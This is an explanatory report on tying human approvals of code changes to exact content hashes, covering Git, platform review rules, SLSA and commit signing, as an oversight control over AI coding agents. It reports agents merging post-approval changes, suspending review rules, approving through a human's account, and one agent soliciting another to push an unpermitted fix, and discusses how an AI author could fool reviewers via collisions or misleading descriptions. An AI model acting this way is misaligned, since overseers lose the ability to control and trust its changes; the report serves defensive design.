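# Binding human approval to the exact artifact inspected in AI oversight pipelines

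## What an approval is and what can change after it

In software development, an approval is a person's recorded decision that a proposed change may go ahead. Teams first used approvals to catch each other's mistakes, but approvals are now also one of the main human controls over AI systems that write code or act on computers. Binding an approval means making it valid only for one exact version of the thing approved, usually by tying it to a short value computed from the content. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code entering the company's codebase as of May 2026. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026), describes a division of labour in which engineers set the intent and keep the final approval.

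In a well-documented case at Bashi AI, a London startup, an AI agent merged code that had changed after an engineer approved it. Agents there had restyled part of the product's interface and split the work into eight pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared branch of the code), each building on the one below. On 14 October 2026, the engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. Less than two minutes later, an agent began merging the upper seven from the top down, and it finished in 58 seconds. Each merge added the upper pull request's changes to the one beneath it, so by the time the agent merged the other six, they no longer matched the versions the engineer had approved. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the platform's records and the agents' transcripts.

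Manji reports no damage. The engineer had approved each part separately, the automated tests passed when they finally ran, and the combined change still needed a fresh approval before it could join the main branch. In the project's first ten weeks, 127 merges had an approval from someone other than the author, and 22 of them, about one in six, had the same mismatch, with the approval given for an earlier version than the one merged. Administrators could merge despite a stale approval. The figures come from one company with three engineers, so they show that the problem occurs in practice but are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

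On GitHub, which hosts Bashi's code, an approval records an account, a version, a verdict and a time, but has no field for conditions. One Bashi engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition"; GitHub stored two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged with the precondition unmet. Few later steps make up for a weak approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five GitHub repositories, where 95% of approved pull requests from agents and 96% of those from people were merged.

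### From proposal to execution

The artifact, meaning the thing approved, may be a code change, a built program, a file or an action that an agent proposes to take. A code change goes through the most stages of these, and who can write to it keeps changing along the way.

The change a person is asked to approve often starts with an agent. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a task, creates a branch (a separate line of development), writes code, runs tests in a temporary environment and opens a pull request, then updates the description with a summary of its changes. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, it can push only to that branch, never directly to the default branch.

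The artifact under review can change while someone is reading it or just afterwards. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that a reviewer who wants changes can mention Copilot in a comment, which sets it to work again, or push commits to the branch directly. At Bashi, in the weeks after the team began working under a review rule, 84 of 332 pull requests received new commits after at least one approval. Some of those commits only pulled in colleagues' latest work.

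Merging can alter the artifact too. Bashi's merge script brought each branch up to date, which could add a commit, and then combined the branch's changes into a single new commit on main. Agents ran most of these merges through the technical lead's account, which could also suspend the review rules, and for a time agents suspended them around individual merges. Manji proposes letting only people change the rules. The forge, the service that hosts the code, enforces those rules. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, point out that developers must trust the forge's software, infrastructure and administrators completely, because they cannot independently check what it enforced.

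A build then turns the source code into a runnable program, and more parties can tamper with the result at this stage. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software on its way from author to user. The working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* covers tampering by people who set the build's parameters, by publishers of the libraries it pulls in, by other builds that share its machine or cache, and by the build platform's administrators. After the build, someone with access to the package registry could still replace the program. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* distinguishes source integrity, which includes that nobody modified the source after it was accepted, from build integrity, which requires that the package be made from the correct, unmodified source. One way to check build integrity is to use reproducible builds, which give identical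 output to anyone who repeats them.

Whoever starts the program also chooses its settings and inputs. An agent's proposed action, such as a bank transfer, has no build step, but the account or file it affects may have changed since a person approved it.

### Hash functions and digital signatures

A verifier, the person or program that decides whether to let an artifact through, needs a compact way to identify exact content. A cryptographic hash function provides this by turning data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called the content hash or digest. The same data always give the same digest, and in practice different data give different digests.

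This is useful for security because the function is one-way and collision-resistant. Nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to data that produce it, or find two different pieces of data with the same digest. For an ideal function with *n*-bit digests, matching a given digest takes around 2^*n* attempts. Finding any colliding pair takes only around 2^(*n*/2), because the searcher can compare every attempt with every other. With 256-bit digests, even finding a colliding pair takes around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

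The lower figure applies when the AI is the author. An outsider replacing someone else's approved file has to match an existing digest, but an author controls both files from the start and only needs to find two with the same digest, one to show the reviewer and one to use. Version 1.0 of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes this danger for SHA-1, an older 160-bit function, and calls for stronger functions such as SHA-256. Git, the dominant system for tracking versions of code, has traditionally used SHA-1. It is no longer safe to assume, as the early guide *The Git Object Model* does, that finding two objects with the same SHA-1 digest is "virtually impossible".

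A digest identifies content, and a digital signature adds evidence of who vouches for it. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a mathematically related public key. Signing software uses the private key and the message's digest to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it against the message. If someone alters the message, its digest changes and the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes.

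Checking a signature establishes only that a person or program used the matching private key. An agent with access to a person's key can produce signatures as valid as the person's own. The verifier also has to know which public keys to trust. Yelgundhalli and colleagues note that Git supports signing but has no mechanism for distributing or managing trusted keys.

### How Git identifies a version

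Git stores three main kinds of object, each under its own digest. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the files and subfolders in a folder, with the name, mode (for instance, whether a file is executable) and digest of each. Each subfolder is itself a tree. A commit records the digest of the top-level tree, the digests of its parent commits, the author, the dates and a message.

The handbook *Pro Git*, on the Git project's website, demonstrates this with a file called test.txt that contains the words "version 1". Git puts a short header in front of the contents, made up of the word "blob", the length in bytes and a zero byte, and hashes the whole. The book then changes the 1 to a 2. The opening characters of the digests are:

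| Object | With "version 1" | With "version 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Blob (the file's contents) | 83baae | 1f7a7a |
| Tree (the folder) | d8329f | 0155eb |
| Commit | fdf4fc | cac0ca |

The one-character edit gives the blob a new digest. The tree contains the blob's digest, so it gets a new digest too, and so does the commit, which contains the tree's digest. The book's example also adds a second file at this step, so its two trees differ by more than the edit, but the edit alone would have changed the tree's digest. According to the book, its printed commit digests may not match the commits shown. When the example later adds the original folder back as a subfolder, its digest is again d8329f, because identical content has an identical digest.

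A commit's digest identifies the exact contents of every file in the version and, through the parent digests, the history behind it. It also changes with details that a reviewer may not care about. For example, correcting a typo in the commit message changes the commit digest but not the tree digest, so an approval tied to the commit is stricter than one tied to the tree.

### The gap between checking and using

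What went wrong at Bashi has an old name in computer security, time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). A system checks a condition, the condition changes, and the system acts as though it still held. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) trace the idea to Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger's 1996 work on file access and look for the problem in AI agents, which read something in one step and rely on it in a later one. They judged that this failure was possible in 56 of 66 realistic office, banking and travel tasks. There is still little research on the subject, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, placed only two papers in this category.

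The classic defences either combine the check and the use into one indivisible step or lock the object between them. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of agent tool calls, which cut the average gap between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. When they added two more defences, the share of executed task runs containing the weakness fell only from 12% to 8%.

Human review and execution are separate steps. Under Bashi's review rule, the median pull request took 21.7 hours from opening to merge. Binding leaves that gap in place and adds a second, much quicker check at the end. Just before the merge or run, the verifier computes the digest of the artifact about to go through and compares it with the digest in the approval. A mismatch either stops the process or cancels the approval and sends the change back to a reviewer. A person does the slow work of reading only once per version.

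For this to work, the verifier must pass on the same bytes it hashed. Otherwise, the data could still change in the shorter period after the comparison. A matching digest also shows only that the hashed data is unchanged. If somebody approves a transfer to pay an invoice, the transfer's digest will still match even though the invoice may have been withdrawn.

### What the approval has to establish

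Whether an approval protected anything depends on whether the approved artifact is the one that runs, whether an authorised person approved it, and whether that person saw the artifact as it is. SLSA's *Source* requirements contain a rule for each. Approval must apply to the final version submitted, two trusted persons (humans whom the organisation has authorised) must agree to it, and the platform must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do.

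An approval can match the exact version merged even if no human approved or properly inspected that version. From 3 October, all 263 merges into Bashi's main branch, excluding those by a bot that updates libraries, had an approval on the exact version merged. For 71 of them, the only such approval came from an agent session acting through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Sometimes Manji had decided and the agent passed the decision on, and sometimes the agent decided. Nobody recorded which, so there is no way to tell who approved each merge, even though the digests match. A reviewer may also have the right version open and still not see it properly. SLSA gives the example of an altered image that the review page displays only as binary data.

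How much can go wrong depends on what the AI can write. A cautious design assumes that the AI controls the code, its description, and perhaps the logs and test reports that reviewers rely on. Ordinary practice already comes close to this. GitHub's agent writes both the code and the description, and GitHub feeds a pull request's title and text to its automated reviewer, so a misleading description could reach a reviewing model as well as a human reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found that characteristics of agents' descriptions were associated with human engagement and the chance of a merge. Logs can also be wrong. A Bashi merge script once misread the test results, and the change log, which agents helped to write, listed four merges as having passed when none had. This was a bug, but someone reading only the log could not have distinguished it from a deliberate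 falsehood.

The assumption is about what the model can access, whatever its aims. Clinton lists compromised agents, and agents manipulated through text they read, among the threats Anthropic designs against. Clinton also describes an incident-response agent that had no permission to change code. On its own initiative, it messaged an agent that did have permission and asked it to push a fix, but a human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that limits should be placed on access and actions rather than in a model's instructions.

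Binding works only if the AI cannot find hash collisions, use an approver's key or account, or rewrite the verifier's records. Even then, it does not stop harmful code that a reviewer has approved, because the code's digest will match the approved one. SLSA lists both the deceived reviewer and the one who approves without reading as threats it does not currently address. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported that, before approving AI-written changes, they gave more importance to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations, and that they were more likely to withhold approval when doubts remained. These are self-reports, and actual habits may be looser. One of Bashi's two reviewing engineers, asked about agent-built pull requests, told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

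## What an approval names and when a change cancels it

To check that an approved code change is still the same, a platform needs a definition of "the same". It can tie the approval to any of four things:

- The diff, meaning the lines the branch adds and removes. Platforms usually compute it against the merge base, the closest common ancestor of the branch and the target branch it will join.
- The branch's latest commit, including its message and history.
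- The branch tree, meaning only the files in that commit.
- The merged tree, meaning all the files as the target branch would hold them after the merge.

The table shows which of these change after four common events. Rebasing a branch means replaying its commits on top of a newer version of the target branch, which Git can do automatically when the two sets of edits do not conflict.

| Event | Diff | Latest commit | Branch tree | Merged tree |
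|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author adds a line | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The author rewords a commit message | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| The author rebases without conflict | Usually the same | Changes | Changes | Usually the same |
| Someone else's change lands on the target | Usually the same | Same | Same | Changes |

A rebase normally doesn't change the merged tree, because it adds to the branch only what the merge would have combined with it anyway. The diff usually stays the same too, but a platform that also compares the unchanged lines around each edit will detect a difference if a colleague has altered one of them. When someone else's change reaches the target branch, the diff changes only if the merge base moves, for example because part of the branch's own work was merged through another pull request.

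The last row matters most for safety. Suppose a reviewer approves a line that calls an existing function to delete log files older than 30 days. Before the merge, a colleague changes the function to count in hours, so the merged program will delete files after 30 hours. The diff, the latest commit and the branch tree are still exactly as the reviewer saw them, and only the merged tree's digest changes.

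This can happen by accident. But where AI agents write most of the code, the same model may have written both changes, and each may look harmless to its own reviewer. Tying approvals to the merged tree would force someone to look again, and gittuf, an open-source security layer for Git, does this in its signed approvals. However, any merge into the target branch would then cancel every open approval, so correcting a help page would send a payment change back to its reviewers. The large review platforms mostly compare diffs instead.

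### GitHub's rules

On GitHub, a new commit does not cancel an approval unless an administrator has turned on the setting for dismissing stale approvals. With that setting on, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, GitHub records the state of the diff when someone approves. If the diff later changes, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. The diff can change after a new commit, an update to the branch with the target's latest work, or the merge of a related pull request.

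The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, recommends the setting for every default branch. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that a developer can get one version approved and push another, or that an attacker can add dangerous code just before the merge. The foundation rates the issue as low severity, which looks lenient for a repository where commits often arrive after approval, as they did in a quarter of Bashi's pull requests.

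GitHub also offers a less strict rule that requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the most recent push. Earlier approvals still count, so if a change needs three approvals, only one reviewer has to have seen the final version. GitHub presents this as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers. For teams worried about "hijacked" pull requests, where someone adds unapproved content after approval, it recommends dismissing stale approvals instead.

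Neither rule necessarily binds administrators. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, branch protection rules do not apply to administrators by default, though a separate setting can include them. Rulesets, a newer system for the same purpose, let listed people, teams and apps bypass the rules. An agent using an exempt account is also exempt.

In June 2023, GitHub fixed three weaknesses in how it matched approvals to changes. One was that GitHub accepted a merge made on someone's own computer as long as it had the right parent commits, even if it contained changes that nobody had reviewed. GitHub now prepares its own merge of the pull request and rejects a local merge unless the contents match exactly, which amounts to comparing the merged trees. This check applies only where the repository has turned on stale-approval dismissal or the last-push rule.

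Another fix dealt with the merge base. In 2021, according to GitHub's *About branch protection rules*, merging the target branch into a pull request did not cancel approvals, because GitHub did not count the merge as modifying code. Since 2023, GitHub has treated an approval as stale if the merge base changes after the review and introduces new changes. If the new merge base introduces none, GitHub usually keeps the approval.

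GitHub also stopped pooling approvals across pull requests that point to the same commit and have the same target. With pooling, a change could reach a protected branch without any one pull request having enough approvals. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. A request for changes on one pull request still blocks any other whose branch points to the same commit.

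An objection is useful only if the author cannot dismiss it. GitHub lets people with write access dismiss a review that is blocking a merge, for instance because the reviewer is away. A coding agent with write access would normally be able to do the same. In July 2026, GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting that limits dismissal to chosen people, teams and apps. The newsletter Main Branch described the change as closing a permission gap, although GitHub's *Restrict review dismissals with protected branches* had already introduced the same control for the older branch protection rules. The setting is optional in both systems.

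### Bitbucket, GitLab and Gerrit

Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting service, has two settings for stale approvals. One removes all approvals whenever the source branch changes. The other does the same unless the diff is unchanged, for example after an empty commit or a rebase that introduces nothing new. Both require the Premium plan, according to Atlassian's *Suggest or require checks before a merge*. Without Premium, Bitbucket only warns about unmet conditions, and users can merge anyway.

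Another Bitbucket option, available without Premium, clears any request for changes when the source branch is modified. Reviewers then don't have to withdraw objections that the author has dealt with. But a new commit clears the objection even if it doesn't fix the problem, in which case the reviewer has to notice and object again. If an agent pushes often, a reviewer could easily miss that an objection was cleared.

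GitLab's default is the opposite of GitHub's. Under GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, available in its Premium and Ultimate tiers, adding changes removes existing approvals unless the project has chosen to keep them. After each push, GitLab computes a patch ID from the diff and compares it with the previous one to decide whether to reset approvals. The Git command that computes the ID ignores line numbers, so code that has only moved down the file keeps the same ID.

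Projects can also choose a narrower reset, in which GitLab removes an approval only if it came from a code owner (someone the project has made responsible for particular files) and those files have changed. This saves work in large repositories, but in the log-deletion example, the approval from the calling code's owner would remain even though the edit to the function had made that approval unsafe. GitLab also lets users override a project's approval rules on an individual merge request (its name for a pull request) by default, so a project that relies on those rules needs to turn this off.

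Gerrit, an open-source review system, gives projects the finest control. Each upload of a change creates a numbered version called a patch set, which reviewers vote on, typically from −2 to +2. By default, a change needs a +2 on its latest patch set and no −2. The `copyCondition` setting determines which votes Gerrit copies from an old patch set to a new one. It can refer to the following kinds of change, all defined in Gerrit's *Review Labels*.

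| Kind of change | What may differ from the previous patch set | Default use |
|---|---|---|
| `NO_CHANGE` | Only the commit's digest | Covered by both defaults below |
| `NO_CODE_CHANGE` | The commit message | Test results ("Verified") |
| `TRIVIAL_REBASE` | The parent commit, if Git resolved no conflicts | Human review ("Code-Review") |
| `TRIVIAL_REBASE_WITH_MESSAGE_UPDATE` | The parent commit and the message | None |
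| `MERGE_FIRST_PARENT_UPDATE` | For a merge commit, the parent on the target branch | None |
| `REWORK` | Anything | None |

By default, Gerrit keeps the human vote and discards the test result after a clean rebase, and does the reverse after a reworded commit message. This makes sense because tests run on the whole set of files, which a rebase changes, while a reviewer reads the diff and the message. Requiring a new vote when the message changes is also worthwhile when an AI writes the message.

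Some of Gerrit's other conditions are much looser. One copies votes if the new patch set touches the same files, even if their contents differ. Another copies votes whenever the uploader belongs to a chosen group. If a project put an agent's account in that group, approvals would carry over to whatever the agent uploaded next.

Gerrit is stricter about objections than Bitbucket's automatic reset. A −2 in the standard review label applies to every later patch set until the reviewer changes it. Gerrit can also lock a patch set to prevent new uploads and rebases during long tests, which is the classic defence of locking the object between the check and the use.

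### Keeping up with the target branch

None of these diff-based rules would catch the log-deletion problem. GitHub has two features that deal with changes on the target branch, and both were designed mainly for automated tests.

Where a repository requires tests to pass, GitHub can also require that a branch include the target's latest commit before merging, which it calls strict checking. When a branch is up to date, its tree is identical to the merged tree, so someone who approves it at that point has approved exactly what will be on the target. But every merge makes all the other open branches out of date. Their authors then have to update them, rerun the tests, and get another approval if the update changes the diff.

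A merge queue avoids most of this work because authors do not have to update their branches themselves. Once a pull request has met the branch's requirements, a user with write access adds it to the queue. GitHub then applies the pull request to the latest version of the target branch, together with any pull requests ahead of it, runs the required tests on the combination and merges it if they pass.

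The tests therefore cover the merged tree, but the reviewer had earlier approved only the diff. A queue would stop the log-deletion change only if a test checked how long the program keeps files. Queues are good at catching incompatible changes that visibly break something, but they protect less against a combination of changes that passes every test and still does something a reviewer would have refused. The second case is the more worrying one when an AI has written the code, and perhaps the tests too.

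### What SLSA requires at its highest level

SLSA is a useful standard for judging these rules. Its Source track, in version 1.2, has four levels. Level 1 requires version control, Level 2 requires a reliable history, and Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of the organisation's rules. Level 4 adds review by two trusted persons, and SLSA sets three conditions for that review.

The approval must cover the final revision, including any changes the author makes during the review. A GitHub repository that leaves stale approvals in place does not meet this condition, at least without further controls. It is less clear whether a clean rebase requires another review. SLSA defines a revision as the files together with details such as the author, the time and the parent commits, which suggests that a rebased revision needs one. But the condition refers to "additional changes", and a clean rebase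 brings in only work already reviewed for the target branch. Diff-based rules seem compatible with the purpose of the condition, if not with its most literal reading.

An approval also holds for only one context, such as a particular branch of a particular repository. Moving reviewed code to another branch requires a new review, though SLSA allows well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch. For example, a script that deletes all customer records may be fine on a branch that runs against invented data but disastrous on one that deploys to real customers. GitHub's decision to stop pooling approvals goes further than this condition requires, because it keeps approvals separate even for pull requests with the same target.

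Finally, the platform must clearly show reviewers the result of accepting the change, which taken literally is the merged tree. Most reviewers see a diff against the merge base, which represents the merged tree less well the more the target branch has changed since that commit.

SLSA Level 4 requires either a trusted uploader and a different trusted reviewer, or two trusted reviewers. An AI agent does not count as a trusted person, so if it uploads its own code, two people have to review the change. If an engineer uploads the agent's code instead, one reviewer is enough, even if the engineer has read none of it.

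Organisations can exempt what SLSA calls a trusted robot, such as a bot that updates libraries. SLSA requires that no one person be able to influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent that acts on instructions it finds in a web page or a bug report would have trouble meeting the spirit of that requirement, even if its program never changed.

SLSA also requires evidence that a control has been in force continuously. If someone turns off the review rule, merges a change and turns the rule back on, the record of continuous enforcement restarts at the next protected revision. At Bashi, where agents suspended the rules for individual merges, each of those merges would have restarted the record.

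### The cost of asking again

Strict rules use up reviewers' time, and users complain most about losing an approval when nobody has edited anything. Before GitLab compared patch IDs, rebasing a feature branch or merging the main branch into it could reset every approval. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* proposed loosening the rule because authors had to seek approval again when nothing had functionally changed. Atlassian added Bitbucket's exception for unchanged diffs for similar reasons, giving amended commit messages and branch updates as examples.

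The exception has not always worked. Atlassian's bug report *PR resets approvals when there are no changes in the diff*, rated as major, describes approvals disappearing after a rebase even with the exception turned on. The only workaround was to approve again. Platforms cannot always avoid such problems by ignoring merge commits, because a merge that resolves a conflict can contain new edits. In *Do not unapprove if the update is a merge commit*, a discussion of a plug-in for self-hosted Bitbucket, a user asked for merge commits to be ignored, and a commenter replied that comparing the diff was the better approach.

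The number of approvals needed can grow quickly when one merge affects many pull requests. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline?* describes teams using Gearset, a deployment tool, who approve a batch of pull requests and find that merging one invalidates the approvals on all the others because of GitHub's merge-base rule. With eight pull requests, a team that re-approved all the remaining ones after each merge would give 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 approvals. A team that re-approved only the next one in line would give 15, compared with eight if merging didn't invalidate any approvals.

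Some developers would rather accept the risk. A contributor to osquery, an open-source tool for monitoring computers, suggested turning dismissal off because it blocked colleagues from merging after they made the small fixes a reviewer had asked for. The contributor had approved knowing the code would be fine with or without those fixes, and trusted the colleague making them. By contrast, *Auto-merge*, from the package-management project Pulp, asks reviewers not to approve until they would accept the code exactly as it stands, since software may merge it as soon as the tests pass.

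Osquery's argument depends on knowing the person who will make the last edit. It is much weaker when an agent makes that edit, because the agent may misunderstand the request, also change something else, or act on text from an attacker. Pulp's rule suits agents better, and it would also have helped with the unmet precondition at Bashi.

AI makes the trade-off harder by increasing the number of changes to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about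 twice as much to review.

Reviewers coped by reviewing a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half of all pull requests. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

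He and colleagues did not measure how many approvals went stale or how carefully people re-approved. Still, a reviewer with twice the workload, asked to approve the same diff a third time, will probably often approve it without reading. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, which leaves more time for other changes to merge into the target branch. The company's revert rate did not rise, so there is no sign that thinner review caused a sudden drop in quality, but reverts would not reveal subtle flaws that nobody noticed. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, and He and colleagues treat the productivity gains as an upper bound.

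Cancelling an approval when the diff changes seems a sensible minimum wherever an AI can push to the branch. It catches every later edit to the proposed change while avoiding most of the interruptions that annoy reviewers. Tying approvals to the latest commit adds many interruptions for modest extra protection, mainly of the commit message. Approving the merged tree protects against the real danger of changes that combine badly, and the extra reviews are easiest to justify on branches where a bad combination would do serious harm.

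### SHA-1 and Git's move to SHA-256

Each of these identifiers is only as reliable as its hash function, and most Git repositories still use SHA-1. Finding a collision in an ideal hash function with SHA-1's output length would take around 2^80 attempts. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI needed only around 2^63 to produce two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Later that year, Git switched to a hardened version of SHA-1 that detects the known form of attack. This makes an immediate attack on a Git approval much harder, but it does not restore SHA-1's original security margin, and someone could find an attack that the detector misses.

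AI models have recently found weaknesses elsewhere in cryptography. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the two companies confirmed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use but did not name an algorithm. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, understands that at least one widely used public-key system is affected. Digital signatures rely on such systems, but nothing published so far suggests that the discoveries weaken SHA-1 or SHA-256.

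If an approval names a SHA-256 digest, that digest has to cover the files themselves, not just the commit. In an ordinary repository, a commit refers to its files through SHA-1 digests, so two colliding files could lead to the same commit and so the same SHA-256 digest. SLSA's format for statements about source code lets a platform include other digests, computed over the contents, alongside the commit digest.

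Git has supported SHA-256 repositories since version 2.29 in 2020. The remaining difficulty is getting old and new repositories to work together, since even a small project may have hundreds of copies that nobody can convert all at once (Corbet, 2025, *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*). The developer brian m. carlson has done almost all of the work on this so far. In September 2025, he estimated that the work would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were done (carlson, 2025, *When should we release Git 3.0?*).

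The plan is for Git 3.0 to use SHA-256 by default, but only for new repositories, and users will still be able to choose SHA-1. For existing projects, carlson has written code that converts a repository while copying it and keeps both sets of digests, though it did not yet work with partial copies or with repositories nested inside others. According to Git's transition plan, versions of Git that do not support SHA-256 stop with an error message when used on a SHA-256 repository.

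Hosting services have been slow to support SHA-256. A developer on the Git mailing list reported that SHA-256 repositories worked on Gitea, an open-source forge, but that GitHub rejected them. As of September 2026, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon*, the latest stable version of Git was 2.55, SHA-1 was still the default, and GitHub did not support SHA-256 repositories. For now, a team on GitHub that ties its approvals to Git's own commit or tree digests has to rely on SHA-1.

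## What a signed commit proves

A commit's digest covers the author's name and email address, but the name may be false because whoever creates the commit types it in and Git does not check it. As Sharma and Kancherla (2025) explain in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, GitHub links the commit to whichever account uses that email address. In 2021, attackers pushed malicious commits to the source code of the PHP programming language under the names of legitimate developers. Signing commits makes such impersonation easier to detect.

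### Making and checking a signature

Git signs the commit object rather than the files themselves. In the example in Git's manual, the signed bytes are a few lines of text: the digests of the tree and the parent commit, the author, the committer (whoever created this commit object, who may not have written the change), two timestamps and the message. Signing works as follows:

1. Git assembles these lines.
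2. A separate signing program uses the private key to compute a signature over them.
3. Git inserts the signature into the commit as an extra header.
4. Git computes the commit's digest over everything, including the signature.

To check a signed commit, Git removes the signature and passes it to the checking program with the remaining bytes. Altering a file changes the tree digest the commit needs, so the old signature is no longer valid. The signature covers the files only through Git's digests, so any weakness in SHA-1 also weakens the signature.

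In the manual's example, the author is A U Thor and the committer is C O Mitter, but the checking program reports a good signature from Eris Discordia. Real commits can have the same mismatch because Git does not require the names to agree. The program also warns that nothing indicates the signature belongs to its supposed owner.

### Kinds of key

Git accepts several kinds of key, which differ mainly in how a verifier connects them to a person. The shares in the table come from *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026), which examined 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them.

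| Kind | Where the key comes from | What links it to a person | Share of signed commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | The developer generates it and can make it expire or revoke it | The developer publishes the public key, for example on a GitHub account | 98.96% |
| SSH | The developer generates it, or reuses the key that logs them in to GitHub | The same | 1.02% |
| X.509 (S/MIME) | An organisation issues a certificate for it | A certificate authority that the verifier trusts | 0.02%, including Gitsign |
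| Gitsign | The software makes a temporary key | A short-lived certificate naming the account the developer logged in with | Included above |

Gitsign is part of Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The developer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the verified login to a temporary signing key. Developers don't have to protect a private key for years, but anyone who can use their login can sign as them.

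### GitHub's Verified badge

GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if its signature passes GitHub's check. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the site compares GPG and SSH signatures with the public keys that users have added to their accounts, and S/MIME signatures with a standard list of certificate authorities. The badge is therefore only as reliable as GitHub's record of which keys belong to which users. Sharma and Kancherla mention a user who exploited a flaw in GitHub's form for updating public keys to add their own key to the Rails project.

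By default, GitHub also shows a commit as "Verified" when one person signs it and names another as its author, even if the named author knows nothing about it. If the named author has turned on vigilant mode, GitHub shows "Partially verified" instead, because the signature does not establish that the author agreed. Vigilant mode also marks unsigned commits in the user's name as "Unverified". Without it, these commits have no label, so a reader has to notice that a badge is missing.

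GitHub checks a signature when someone pushes the commit, stores a timestamped record of the result and does not check again. This keeps a project's history verified after a developer leaves and their key expires. But if a thief signs and pushes commits with a stolen key before the owner revokes it, those commits also stay marked as verified. Anyone investigating the theft would have to compare the times in GitHub's records with the time the key was stolen.

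### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows which key signed a commit and that the content has not changed since, but a reviewer usually needs to know more.

Developers sign a commit when they create it, normally before they open a pull request. The signature therefore predates any review and is the same whether reviewers later approve the change, reject it or never read it. A reviewer who wants to leave cryptographic evidence of the review has to sign a separate statement.

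The signed bytes also contain no branch or repository name. Suppose a developer signs a commit that turns off password checks, intending it only for a test branch. If someone later points the main branch at that commit, its signature will still be valid. Whoever controls the server could also present an old signed version as the latest, perhaps to hide a security fix. Earlier research on such attacks, cited by Sharma and Kancherla, proposed a signed log of developers' actions as the remedy.

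A signature also does not show that a person was present. Software does the signing, and the signature is the same whether a person or a script starts the process. The timestamps are text that the committer's computer supplied. The signature prevents later changes to them but does not make them accurate.

### Signatures after a merge

A signature can also be lost before the code reaches the main branch, depending on how the team merges. The signed bytes include the parent's digest, so moving a commit onto a new parent breaks the signature even if every file stays the same.

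| Merge method on GitHub | What reaches the target branch | Signatures there |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit (the default) | The original commits, plus a new one that joins them to the target | The developers' signatures on the original commits and GitHub's on the new one |
| Squash | One new commit containing all the branch's changes | GitHub's only |
| Rebase | A modified copy of each commit | None |

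GitHub signs commits that users make through its web interface, including merges. It does not sign the copies that a rebase produces, because it did not create their content and does not have the developers' private keys. GitHub suggests that developers instead rebase on their own computers, sign the new commits, and push them. Squashing also produces a signed commit, as noted in an answer to a developer's question, *Verified signatures are gone after I pressed "Rebase and merge"*, but the signature is GitHub's.

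After a squash, someone inspecting the main branch can confirm that GitHub created the commit, but can't check the developers' signatures without finding the original branch. They also have to trust that GitHub combined the changes correctly. Sharma and Kancherla describe research on this weakness, which found that an attacker who controls the server can alter a change submitted through the website, and GitHub will still show the commit as verified.

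At Bashi, for example, GitHub's signature on a squashed commit would look the same whether the technical lead or an agent using the lead's account had run the merge.

In Mockus's data, GitHub's key had signed commits under 30.4 million of the 39.1 million author names and addresses with any signed commit. After merging duplicate identities, Mockus found that 50.3% of authors had signatures only from a platform, 49.0% had no signed commits, and 0.74% had a signing key of their own. For most developers with a Verified badge, then, the badge shows that they used GitHub's website or a similar service, not that they control a key.

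### When the signer is an AI

In April 2026, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* announced that the coding agent would sign every commit and that these commits would appear as Verified. GitHub says the badge gives users confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. These assurances are useful, particularly for tracing a fault to the agent that caused it, but neither shows that a human approved the commit, because the agent signs it before any human has looked at it.

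GitHub lets administrators require signed commits on a branch. Until the change in April, this rule kept Copilot's agent out of repositories that used it entirely, so a team might reasonably have treated the rule as a guarantee that people wrote the code. The rule no longer guarantees that, and a team that wants a person to approve the agent's commits now needs a separate rule.

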